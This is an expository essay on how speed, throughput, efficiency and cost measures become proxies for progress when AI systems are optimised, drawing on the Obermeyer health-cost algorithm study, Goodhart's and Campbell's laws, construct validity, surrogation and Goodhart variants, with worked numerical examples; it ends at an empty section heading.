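# Speed, efficiency and throughput as proxies for progress in systems optimised by AI

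## What does it mean for an AI system to inherit a measure of success?

A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for a goal, the outcome people want. Hospitals, for example, want healthy patients and count the days each one spends in a bed. Software companies want programs that people use and count the changes their engineers submit. Organisations rely heavily on proxies because they are quick and easy to measure, whereas progress towards a goal tends to be slow to show and open to argument.

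When an organisation adopts an AI system, it has to decide how to judge whether the system is doing well. The easiest choice is a number the organisation already has. An inherited measure is a proxy that managers, accountants or engineers built for an earlier use and that is applied to an AI system without a new test of whether it fits. Measures of speed and cost are obvious candidates because factories and offices have long used them.

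Speed is the time that one task takes. Throughput is the number of units completed per period, so a manager can raise it by hiring more people, even if no one works faster. Efficiency is output divided by input, such as letters sorted per hour of labour. Margin is revenue minus cost, as a share of revenue. The arithmetic is simple in each case, but defining the terms is difficult. Throughput depends on what counts as a completed unit, efficiency on what counts as output and as input, and margin on what the customer has agreed to pay for.

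A measure's horizon is the length of time over which people count results. Optimisation pressure is how hard a system or organisation searches for actions that raise the proxy. Software that tries thousands of variants and keeps the one that scores best applies much more pressure than a supervisor who glances at a weekly chart of the same proxy.

### A support desk

Suppose the staff of a support desk spend 12 minutes on each ticket, closing 5 an hour, and solve the customer's problem in 80% of them, or 4 an hour. The company then installs an AI system that its developers have tuned for short handling time. The system spends 8 minutes on each ticket, closing 7.5 an hour, but solves the problem in only 50% of them, or 3.75 an hour. Throughput has risen by 50%, but the desk solves about 6% fewer problems an hour.

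Suppose also that an hour of the desk's work costs $30 both before and after the change.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets closed per hour | 5 | 7.5 |
| Minutes per ticket | 12 | 8 |
| Cost per closed ticket | $6.00 | $4.00 |
| Margin, if a client pays $8 per closed ticket | 25% | 50% |
| Problems solved per hour | 4.0 | 3.75 |
| Cost per solved problem | $7.50 | $8.00 |
| Margin, if a client pays $10 per solved problem | 25% | 20% |

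The first four rows improve and the last three get worse, and all seven describe the same hour of work.

The faster desk breaks even at a solution rate of 53%, where 7.5 tickets yield 4.0 solved problems. In general, if throughput rises by a factor *k*, the solution rate can fall to 1/*k* of its old value before the number of solved problems drops. Above that threshold, the rise in throughput still brings a rise in solved problems. At a solution rate of 60%, the desk would solve 4.5 problems an hour, a gain of 12.5%. If the rate had stayed at 80%, solved problems would have risen by 50%, as closed tickets did. Speed can therefore be a good guide to how many problems are solved, but nobody can tell from the ticket count alone whether it is.

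The count is even harder to interpret because some customers whose problems weren't solved write in again, and each return is a new ticket. If they all come back until someone solves their problem, and every attempt has the same chance of success, a hundred problems produce an average of 100 / 0.80 = 125 tickets under the old arrangement and 100 / 0.50 = 200 under the new one. A manager who measures output by closed tickets will see a 60% increase, although customers have no more problems than before.

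The saving also depends on how long the work is followed. Giving each of a hundred customers one answer used to take 20 hours and now takes 13.3, a saving of a third. Answering them until every problem is solved used to take 25 hours and now takes 26.7. If half of the customers whose problems remain unsolved give up after each failed attempt, the desk now spends 17.8 hours on the hundred problems, down from 22.2. The saving in labour then lasts because customers stop asking, and the desk solves 67 of the problems where it used to solve 89.

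### How a measure gets into a system

A measure can enter an AI system by three routes, and one system may be open to all of them.

The most visible route is the written objective, because anyone who can read it can see what the developers chose to measure. To train a machine-learning system, developers adjust its internal numbers over many rounds to raise (or lower) the value of a formula. They call this formula an objective function or, in reinforcement learning, where the system learns by trial and error, a reward. If the support desk's developers give one point for each closed ticket and subtract a little for every minute, training will strengthen any behaviour that ends conversations quickly, whether or not the customer's printer works.

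A system can also inherit a measure of success from the labels and logs it learns from. A label is the recorded answer for a past case, which the system learns to predict. The developers might write an objective that never mentions speed, such as predicting which reply will solve the problem, and then need thousands of past tickets labelled "solved". If staff ticked the "solved" field in the old ticketing software whenever they closed a ticket, the system learns to produce closures, even though its written objective is still to solve problems. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses the term "label bias" for cases where a biased proxy replaces the ideal prediction target. Even an archive with no labels can bias a system towards speed, because an agent who closes ten tickets an hour leaves twice as many conversations to imitate as one who closes five.

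The last way a system can inherit a measure of success is through the test people use to decide which versions to keep. If a team trains twenty versions on good labels with a good objective, runs each for a week, and releases the one with the shortest handling time, it has optimised for handling time by hand. Buyers do the same when they compare rival products on a single score.

### Health-care cost in place of health need

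A well-known case of the label route comes from American hospitals in the 2010s. Health systems ran "high-risk care management" programmes, which gave patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places were scarce, so commercial software scored the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such system. The system automatically marked patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and sent the cases of those above the 55th to their own doctors to consider. By industry estimates, tools of this class covered roughly 200 million people a year. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the study in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, for a course on responsible data science.

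The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. It used age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs from a year of insurance claims, but not race. Spending is a clear example of an inherited measure because insurers already recorded it for their own purposes. It was a sensible choice, since the programmes existed partly to save money and sicker people cost more on average.

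Obermeyer and colleagues had access, rare for outsiders, to the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective function, and to the medical records of the people it had scored. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. At each level of the score, they compared patients' later costs with how ill they were. The algorithm predicted costs well, as Black patients in the top 5% of scores cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But it was a poor guide to illness, since Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

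Both results can hold because spending on Black patients was $1,801 less per year than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain the gap, the researchers point to earlier work on barriers to care and on how the health system treats Black patients. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of spending underestimated these patients' need. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other clinical measurements showed the same pattern, which helps because a count of diagnosed conditions is also a proxy, since a diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor.

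The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The experiment also shows how a test used to choose between algorithms can keep a poor label in use. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all spending under the model trained on total cost, but 12.1% under the model trained on chronic conditions. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including the one under study, by how accurately they predicted cost. A developer who had switched to chronic conditions, the label closer to the goal, would probably have ranked lower in that comparison.

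Review by doctors did little to correct the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Changing the label reduced the disparity far more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. These figures measure who would get a high score, not whether the patients selected under the new label went on to better health.

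*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional test of validity would have endorsed the original label, cost, as a reliable, well-measured stand-in for need. Cost tracked need across the whole population but failed for a group whose access to care differed, and a single average could not reveal that.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The hospital algorithm failed because cost had never matched need for some patients, not because anyone gamed it. Two well-known laws describe a different failure, in which a measure works until people start to rely on it.

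Around 1970, the economist Charles Goodhart worked at the Bank of England on an equation that predicted how much money people would hold, given their incomes and the interest rate. The Bank used his results as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending. Within a couple of years the equation had broken down, which Goodhart attributes largely to the change of policy, because banks were now free to compete and offered far more attractive rates on deposits. He noticed that similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and almost always most badly for whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its indicator. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls putting this into a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. The standard wording, which Goodhart (2006) repeats, is that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to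 collapse" when someone uses it for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about British universities in 1997.

Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more prone it becomes to corruption and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. The psychologist Donald Campbell set it out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented in Hungary in 1974. Goodhart's law describes a relationship that ceases to hold, and Campbell's law adds that the work itself is damaged. One case in the reprint, Campbell (2011), is similar to the support desk. When an employment office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff held quick, ineffective interviews.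 When it judged them by job placements, they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. In another of his examples, Soviet nail factories made their largest nails when the target was total weight and their smallest when it was the number of items.

Campbell called his own evidence "predominantly anecdotal", and he named indicators that had held up fairly well, such as the American census and cost-of-living index. He also thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators if teachers taught for general competence. In their original forms, both laws describe tendencies (formal versions of Goodhart's law came later), and neither is a reason to assume that a particular measure must fail. Both also came from observing how people and institutions adapt to a rule. An AI system can reach the same result without intending to game anything, if its training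 searches widely enough for whatever raises the number.

### Attenuation, fade-out and reversal

A gain in speed can also be worth less than it first appeared even when no measure has collapsed. Attenuation means that a gain at one stage of production is smaller, but still positive, at a later stage. For example, the support desk with a solution rate of 60% closes 50% more tickets but solves only 12.5% more problems. An attenuated gain may last indefinitely and be well worth having.

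In a fade-out, the gain shrinks towards zero over time. For example, a desk with a new tool might solve 20% more problems than a comparable desk in the first month, 8% more in the sixth, and hardly any more after a year. In a reversal, a short-run gain becomes a long-run loss. The desk that saved 6.7 hours on its first replies to a hundred customers, but had lost 1.7 hours overall once they had all come back, went through a reversal in hours of labour. Its rate of solved problems did not reverse, because it was lower from the first hour and only the proxy ever improved.

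To find attenuation, researchers have to measure two stages of the same process, such as tickets closed and problems solved. To find fade-out or reversal, they have to repeat the same measurement at several dates, preferably alongside a group that went without the change. A 20% gain in closed tickets over a four-week trial is consistent with any of the three, and also with a lasting gain that carries through fully to problems solved.

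## Are speed and efficiency neutral measures of progress?

Speed is close to neutral as a measure of time, but using it to measure progress requires judgments about what is worth having. Two people can agree on how long a support ticket took, whatever they think of the support desk. Before that time can indicate progress, someone has to decide which tasks count, when each one is finished and who bears the consequences of mistakes. The engineers and managers who developed measures of speed and efficiency made these decisions for their own factories, often openly. People who later use the measures elsewhere tend to overlook those decisions.

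### Stopwatches, engines and sales

The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor made the stopwatch a management tool from the 1880s onwards. In *Shop Management* (1903), he wrote that his chief object was to promote the accurate study of how long work takes. He also wanted to combine high wages for workers with low labour costs for employers. An observer would split a job into small movements, time each one, add up the times and add an allowance for rest and delays. Managers then used the total as a standard when they set pay. The readings might be exact, but the standard also depended on whom the observer timed (Taylor favoured "first-class" men) and how generous the allowance was. Moulders at the US Army's Watertown Arsenal walked out over a stopwatch study in 1911, and Congress later barred the army from paying for such studies.

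In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), Taylor warned that when pay depends on quantity, "the quality is apt to deteriorate", and he advised managers to secure quality before they tried to raise output. His example was a factory where women picked defective balls out of batches of steel bearings. Four trusted inspectors re-examined batches that others had checked the day before, and a chief inspector re-examined some of their batches. Every two or three days, the foreman also tested the four with a batch that contained a known number of defects, which they couldn't tell from an ordinary batch.

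Taylor recounts in *Shop Management* that the managers only then brought in stopwatches, daily records of each woman's quantity and quality, and wages that depended on both. By his account, 35 inspectors came to do the work of 120, and more accurately. Taylor was a consultant describing his own success, so the figures deserve some caution. But if they are right, the rise in speed was real progress, and the managers could know this because they checked the balls separately.

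Engineers had a stricter measure for machines. The efficiency of a motor is the useful work it delivers divided by the energy it consumes, so a motor that draws 1,000 joules and delivers 900 is 90% efficient. Both quantities have the same unit and energy is conserved, so the ratio can't exceed 100% and the other 100 joules must have been lost, mostly as heat. Even here, what counts as "useful" depends on the purpose. An old-fashioned light bulb turns about 5% of its electricity into visible light and most of the rest into heat, so it is inefficient as a lamp but efficient as a heater for chicks.

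Managers adopted the efficiency ratio but measured output and input in different units, so a measure such as letters sorted per hour has no natural upper limit. It also doesn't show how many letters went to the wrong town.

Eliyahu Goldratt, an Israeli physicist who became a management writer, defined throughput as the rate at which a system generates money through sales (Murphy 2003, summarising Goldratt's 1990 book *The Haystack Syndrome*). If a company spends $30 on materials to make a $100 sale, throughput rises by $70. If the goods sit in a warehouse, throughput doesn't rise until a customer buys them.

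The difference can be large. Suppose a factory sells 700 lamps a month at $10 each. Materials cost $3 a lamp, and wages and rent come to $3,000 a month however many lamps it makes. The factory raises monthly production from 1,000 lamps to 1,500 but still sells 700. Output rises by 50%, and the full cost of each lamp falls from $6 to $5. Under conventional accounting, which values unsold lamps at what they cost to make, reported profit would rise from $2,800 to $3,500. Goldratt's throughput stays at $4,900, and the month's cash flow goes from a surplus of $1,000 to a deficit of $500. Goldratt also complained that this accounting rule made managers who sensibly ran down their stock appear to be lowering profit.

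Goldratt's definition isn't neutral either. He held that a company's owners alone decide its goal, and that the goal is to make money now and in the future. By that standard, a pharmacy improves when it makes more money by selling customers pills they don't need.

Production engineers have a different safeguard. IEEE's *Throughput Or Production Rate* counts only units that meet specifications and have been accepted by the next stage of the process. In computing, throughput usually means the number of items a machine processes per second, whether or not the results are good or wanted. That is a sensible way to choose a computer chip, but it becomes misleading when a manager treats a rise in documents drafted or tickets closed as though customers had paid for each one.

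### What has to be true for speed to mean progress

If the definition of output doesn't include a sale or an inspection, a rise in output per hour is good evidence of progress only if the units are alike, someone else is responsible for quality, the saved time has a use and the accounting period is long enough. Many workplaces meet all these conditions, but any of them can fail for ordinary reasons.

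Average speeds are hard to compare when the mix of work changes. Suppose half of a support desk's tickets are password resets that take 6 minutes and half are technical faults that take 18, for an average of 12. If an AI system takes over the resets, the staff's average time per ticket rises by 50%, to 18 minutes, although each of them works as fast as before. Conversely, a person or system that can choose its cases can look faster just by picking the simple ones. Comparing tickets of the same type, or assigning them at random, largely solves the problem.

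The bearing factory could rely on speed because it had inspectors. A company loses that protection if it cuts inspectors to save money, judges them by speed as well, or produces more than they can examine. Its old checks may also miss new kinds of defect. A gauge will catch a ball of the wrong size, but a reviewer who reads mainly for tone and spelling can miss a mistake in a fluent reply to a customer.

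The value of saved time depends on what people do with it. Goldratt's imaginary plant has a resource that the company needs for only 1,800 of its 2,400 minutes a week. A production manager who hates to see it idle can run it for the other 600, but Murphy explains that the surplus just becomes stock. Speeding up that resource would only lengthen its idle time. An office gains equally little if its clerks save four minutes on each ticket but have no other work and stay until five o'clock anyway, or if the extra output only joins a queue at the next desk. It is much safer to assume that saved time is useful where there is a backlog of useful work, such as patients waiting for scans, because the saved minutes can go to the next person in line.

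An accounting period is too short if it ends before problems appear. The lamp factory's extra profit lasts only until the company has to write off the lamps it can't sell, and fast replies to customers look good until the customers write back. A longer period isn't always better, though. If nearly every defect shows up within a week, a manager who waits a year only delays a useful decision. In some work, such as running an ambulance service, speed is part of the goal.

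### Efficiency in machine-learning research

The people who design AI systems have their own inherited ideas of efficiency. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 highly cited papers published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. Six researchers read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions line by line and noted each property presented as desirable. They found performance in 96 papers, efficiency in 84, and justice, autonomy and respect for persons in none. Sixty-eight papers mentioned no societal need for the work, and only 15 even partly justified their connection to one.

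In these papers, efficiency mostly meant doing more rather than using less. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency also valued needing few resources. Many offered evidence that a method made larger models or datasets practical, but none offered evidence that it would reduce the demand for hardware or help poorly funded groups. Birhane and colleagues compare this to Jevons' paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use.

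The study is good evidence of what influential researchers advertised but weaker evidence of what their work did, because an algorithm that runs on cheap hardware can help a poor laboratory even if its inventors never mention that benefit. Coding values also takes judgement. Pairs of annotators agreed on 87% of their decisions about sentences but only moderately on which values a whole paper promoted (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much more closely on how common the values were relative to one another. The researchers' broader conclusion, that the field defines these values in ways that concentrate power, is an interpretation of the texts and doesn't follow from the counts alone. Still, a technical style doesn't prove that research is neutral. *Making Intelligence* (2022) argues that research on IQ tests and machine-learning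 benchmarks embodies ethical and political values even when the researchers never appeal to any.

Machine-learning researchers also disagree about how to measure efficiency. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) examines three common indicators. The parameter count is the number of values in a model that training can adjust. FLOPs are the arithmetic operations the model needs. Speed is how quickly a particular machine runs it. Researchers often report only one or two of these and assume the others would lead to the same conclusion.

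One of their examples is a vision transformer, a model that cuts an image into square patches and processes each patch as a unit. With patches 8 pixels wide, the model had 86.5 million parameters and took 7.17 milliseconds per image. With patches 64 pixels wide, it had 95.3 million parameters and took 0.11 milliseconds. Judged by its parameters, the coarse version is about 10% more expensive, yet it ran some 65 times faster. (It also sees less detail, so neither figure settles which is the better model.)

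A system optimised for one of these indicators can do poorly on another. EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers, came from an automated search for designs that needed few operations. When Dehghani and colleagues plotted accuracy against operations or parameters, EfficientNets were among the best models. When they plotted accuracy against throughput, a rival family called Swin Transformers led, and EfficientNets ran more slowly than rivals with a similar number of operations. A count of operations leaves out the time a chip spends moving data in memory and the delays when some operations must wait for others to finish. *The Framework Tax* (2023) reports that in language processing, too, operation and parameter counts often fail to predict efficiency in practice.

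Dehghani and colleagues found that most of the indicators rise and fall together among variants of a single model family, so a researcher comparing a small EfficientNet with a large one could often rely on any of the three. The indicators conflict mainly when researchers compare different designs. Speed also has the weakness that it depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written. Newer models have replaced most of those in the study, but chips still have to move data.

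Comparisons of training time also depend on the accounting period. Dehghani and colleagues reproduce the learning curves of an image model that earlier researchers had trained on a short schedule and a long one. The short schedule gave higher accuracy early on but a significantly worse final model. An engineer who ended the comparison early would have chosen the wrong schedule, even with accurate measurements of both speed and accuracy.

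### Construct validity

Social scientists use the term "construct validity" for whether a number measures what it is meant to measure. A construct is something people can't observe directly, such as poverty, good teaching or progress. To measure one, they need an operationalisation, which is a rule for turning observations into a number. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that computer scientists often treat a construct and its operationalisation as the same thing. One of their examples is the use of health-care cost to measure health need.

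They separate validity from reliability, which is whether a measure gives similar results when the thing measured hasn't changed. In one of their cases, a statistical model that used pupils' test scores rated a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Measures of speed rarely have this problem, since two timings of the same task will nearly match. That makes them attractive, but even a perfectly repeatable measure can measure the wrong thing.

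Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. If a support desk measures good service by minutes per ticket, each aspect raises a different question about that measure.

| Aspect | Question for the support desk |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Is it plausible that shorter tickets mean better service? |
| Content validity | Does handling time cover everything that matters about service, and nothing else? |
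| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures of service that people already have good reason to trust? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it partly reflect something else, such as how hard the tickets are? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts outside the measure, such as whether customers renew? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded beliefs about service, for example that training improves it? |
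| Consequential validity | What happens to customers and staff when managers act on it? |

Handling time has good face validity because customers dislike waiting, but poor content validity because it leaves out whether the printer works. Measures can easily seem to have convergent validity when they don't. Cost per ticket would probably agree closely with minutes per ticket, but only because wages make up most of the cost. Jacobs and Wallach give a similar warning about models that predict whether defendants will commit new crimes. Two models that both use arrests as a stand-in for crimes may agree with each other and share the same flaw.

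Validity is a matter of degree and depends on the use. Minutes per ticket may be valid enough for planning next week's shifts but far too weak a measure for training an AI system. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework from *Measurement and Fairness* to language models that judge other systems' output. If a company uses such a model to check quality while another system speeds up, the model's scores need as much scrutiny as the speed figures.

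### The argument over metrics

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a harm that better measurement wouldn't cure. People with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers simplified, usually numerical, versions of those values, and the simple versions take over their reasoning. Someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up caring about steps. Applicants to American law schools once had to think about what sort of legal education they wanted, but now that there is a national ranking, many just try to get into the highest-ranked school they can.

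Large institutions need values in a form that thousands of people can apply in the same way. Nguyen's main complaint is that people who adopt those values wholesale stop adjusting them to their own lives, not that the ranking is inaccurate. One could reply that many people use a simple number without giving up anything. A runner may try for a faster time all spring and still know why she runs. Nguyen can accept this, because his criticism applies to cases where the number replaces a person's own values. He explains how this happens and why it matters, but doesn't establish how common it is.

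The historian Jerry Muller is more concerned with institutions. In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), he criticises what he calls metric fixation, the belief, held even when results are poor, that standardised numbers can replace experienced judgement, that publishing them will keep institutions honest, and that rewarding staff for good numbers is the best way to motivate them. Muller gives examples of failure from schools, hospitals, police forces and armies. He doesn't oppose measurement itself, and he praises doctors who collect figures to find and fix their own problems.

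*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) argues that AI makes the problems with metrics more serious, because most current AI methods optimise a metric and do so very effectively. It also argues that metrics favour the short term, because clicks, monthly cancellations and quarterly earnings are much easier to measure than trust or reputation and so get more attention from organisations. This is plausible, but the evidence consists of case studies in which something went wrong, so it can't show how often metrics have this effect.

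One of those cases fits the argument only loosely. The American bank Wells Fargo wanted lasting relationships with its customers and took cross-selling, or selling them further products, as a sign of such relationships. It then pressed its staff so hard to cross-sell that they opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. The measure did cover a shorter period than the goal, but the pressure and the sales culture seem to have caused most of the harm. Thomas and Uminsky still support metrics, but recommend using several at once, combining them with people's descriptions of their own experience, and involving those whom the system will affect. They also mention SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company that measured performance over three different periods, so relying on metrics doesn't have to mean focusing on the short term.

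Defenders of numbers can ask what people would use instead. Without common figures, a hospital manager can't tell whether her patients wait longer than those across town, and the patients have little evidence to challenge her if she says all is well. People also need numbers to discover that other numbers are misleading. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the hospital algorithm's bias only because they had counts of illness to compare with its scores.

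In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials often turn to numbers out of weakness. Officials whom outsiders distrust can more easily defend a decision that followed a rule, because it looks impartial. For example, the US Army Corps of Engineers developed strict cost-benefit rules for its dams and flood defences while rival agencies, railways and power companies were attacking its projects. British actuaries, who had more professional standing, told a parliamentary committee in 1853 that no formula could replace their judgement.

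Porter's history supports both sides. A rule restrains officials who would otherwise favour their friends, which matters most to people without influence. But officials may also keep using a number because they can defend it, even if it's a poor guide to the goal. Similarly, a manager who has to justify an expensive AI system to a sceptical board may report hours saved because that figure is easy to defend.

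Separating claims about measurement from claims about incentives makes much of the dispute easier to judge. A claim about measurement would hold even if nobody's pay or reputation depended on the number. For example, health-care spending understates the needs of people with poor access to care, whether or not anyone earns a bonus from it. Thomas and Uminsky's point that short-run quantities are easier to record is also a claim about measurement. In both cases the remedy is to measure something else or measure for longer.

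Measuring speed can also change how people behave once the number matters to them. In the 2000s, England's health service set targets for waits in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky recount that some hospitals made patients wait in queues of ambulances, and that some put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been. More accurate timing would have done little to help, but lower stakes or a broader set of measures might have. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses.

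Muller's objections to bonuses and published rankings are mostly about incentives, while his objection to replacing judgement with numbers is largely about measurement. The distinction matters for AI because a system in training has no salary or career to protect. Abolishing staff bonuses won't help if developers still train the system to close tickets as fast as possible.

### Surrogation

Nguyen's argument doesn't fall clearly on either side, because it concerns what people come to care about. Accounting researchers have run experiments on a closely related tendency, in which managers act as though a measure were the strategy it is meant to represent. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler call this surrogation. For instance, a manager whose job is to improve customer satisfaction may start to treat the survey score as if it were customer satisfaction.

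In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that people in the role of managers tended to maximise the measure even when doing so worked against the strategy. Paying them according to the measure strengthened this tendency, but it persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and even when they changed the incentives to penalise chasing the measure. Self-interest therefore can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that people replace a hard question, such as how well the strategy is going, with an easy one, such as what the score is, without noticing.

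Later experiments in *Surrogation Fundamentals* (Black, Meservy and colleagues, 2021) found that merely showing managers a measure could be enough for them to treat it as the goal, even when they were told that it would count no more towards their pay than other measures. *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation through Narrative Reporting* (Jeremiah Bentley, 2019) found that pay can also work indirectly. People who distorted their decisions to suit a measure that affected their pay came to believe more strongly that the measure drove the outcome, possibly because this belief made their behaviour easier to justify.

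Several changes reduced surrogation. In the 2012 experiments, people surrogated less when their pay depended on several measures of the strategy instead of one. Choi, Hecht and Tayler reported in 2013 that managers who helped to choose the strategy were less prone to it, although joining the discussion without a say in the choice didn't seem to help. Bentley found that letting people explain their decisions in words also reduced it. Experiments like these isolate causes well, but they can't measure how common surrogation is in real companies or how much it costs them.

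Jeff Reinking, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton studied 27 middle and senior managers and found that some executives deliberately designed dashboards, screens of key figures, so that staff would treat the figures as the strategy. Operational managers believed that this improved performance when the figures matched the strategy and the dashboard was good. They may well be right. A bearing inspector who cared only about her daily record would have served Taylor's factory well, because the record covered quality as well as quantity. But the study relied on managers' own views of performance, and people who treat a dashboard as the strategy will find it hard to notice when the two diverge.

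## Why can optimising a proxy harder move it away from the goal?

A manager who keeps the goal in mind can still move away from it by searching too hard for whatever raises the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms behind this: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once, and all matter more the harder the proxy is optimised.

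### Four mechanisms

In the regressional mechanism, selecting for high scores on an imperfect proxy favours options whose scores are high through lucky error, as well as options that are good. When the support desk's developers run twenty versions of their software for a week each and release the fastest, the winner is probably better than average, but it probably also had an easy week, so it will tend to slow down after release.

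In the extremal mechanism, optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which people observed it alongside the goal. A support desk might find that, among tickets lasting 8 to 15 minutes, the shorter ones are more often solved, because staff are quick with problems they understand. A system that pushes handling time down to 90 seconds is far outside that range, and nobody can deal with a complicated complaint that quickly. Manheim and Garrabrant say this failure can occur either because people fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line to a curve, or because the relationship itself changes beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

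The causal mechanism occurs when acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal. Suppose that in a chain of shops, well-trained staff raise margins by wasting less stock and also keep customers loyal. Head office notices that shops with high margins have loyal customers, so it puts up prices everywhere to increase margins. Margins rise but loyalty doesn't, because the loyalty came from staff training, which the price rise didn't improve.

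The adversarial mechanism requires other people or systems with their own aims. For example, a contractor paid for each closed ticket can split one complaint into three tickets. Manheim and Garrabrant call cases like this, where the reward itself creates the motive, cobra effects. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the money.

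A remedy for one mechanism may do nothing for another. Testing each version of the software for a month instead of a week would reduce the effect of luck, but it wouldn't stop the contractor from splitting tickets.

### The best of 1,000

In a simple model of the regressional case, each option's proxy score is its goal value plus an independent error, and the goal value and the error each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An option with a goal value of 1 is then one standard deviation better than average.

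The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score is about 4.6. The goal and the error have equal variance, so on average each contributes half of any score, and the winner's goal value is about 2.3. In general, the goal's expected share of a score equals the goal's variance divided by the sum of the two variances, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

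An option worth 2.3 falls short of the 4.6 its score suggested, but it is far better than an option picked at random, which is worth 0 on average. It is also about 70% as good as the option worth 3.2 that we would have found by choosing with a perfect measure. Searching harder still improves the result, although it widens the gap between score and true worth. The best of a million options scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4.

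*Embedded Agency* suggests using Bayesian statistics to correct this kind of error, which here means halving every score. Halving removes the bias from the forecast but leaves the same version in first place. A Bayesian correction can change the choice only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one version of the software scores 4 after a week's trial, with an error variance of 1, and another scores 3 after four weeks, with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected goal values are 2.0 and 2.4, so the version with the lower score is the better choice.

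### Errors with a heavy tail

The calculation assumes that errors are normally distributed. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Formally, the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *x*. Throughput figures could easily have heavy-tailed errors. For example, a bug that closes and reopens the same ticket all night might add thousands of closures to one version's count.

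This example keeps the goal as before but replaces the normal error with a heavy-tailed one that has the same mean and variance. The error is equally likely to be negative or positive, and its size is at least 0.58 and exceeds *x* with probability (0.58/*x*)³. The table gives the average goal value of the options with the highest scores.

| Options kept, by proxy score | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
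|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Top 0.01% | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Top 0.001% | 3.2 | 0.1 |

With mild selection, the two proxies are about equally good. When selection is stricter than the top 1%, the heavy-tailed proxy gets steadily worse, until the options chosen with it are barely better than average.

To score above 10, an option with a goal value of 0 needs an error above 10, while an option with a goal value of 1 needs an error above 9. If errors are normal, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so a very high score is strong evidence of a good option. If errors have the heavy tail, it is only 37% more likely, and the better option is only 3% more likely than the other to score above 100. Nearly every option that scores above 100 does so because of an extremely large error, and errors that large are almost as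 common among bad options as among good ones.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for error that is independent of the goal. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected goal value returns to its ordinary average as the cut-off on the proxy rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value rises without limit.

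Both proxies in the table have a correlation of 0.71 with the goal, so a company that checked only the correlation could not tell them apart.

### Weak, strong and benign versions of the law

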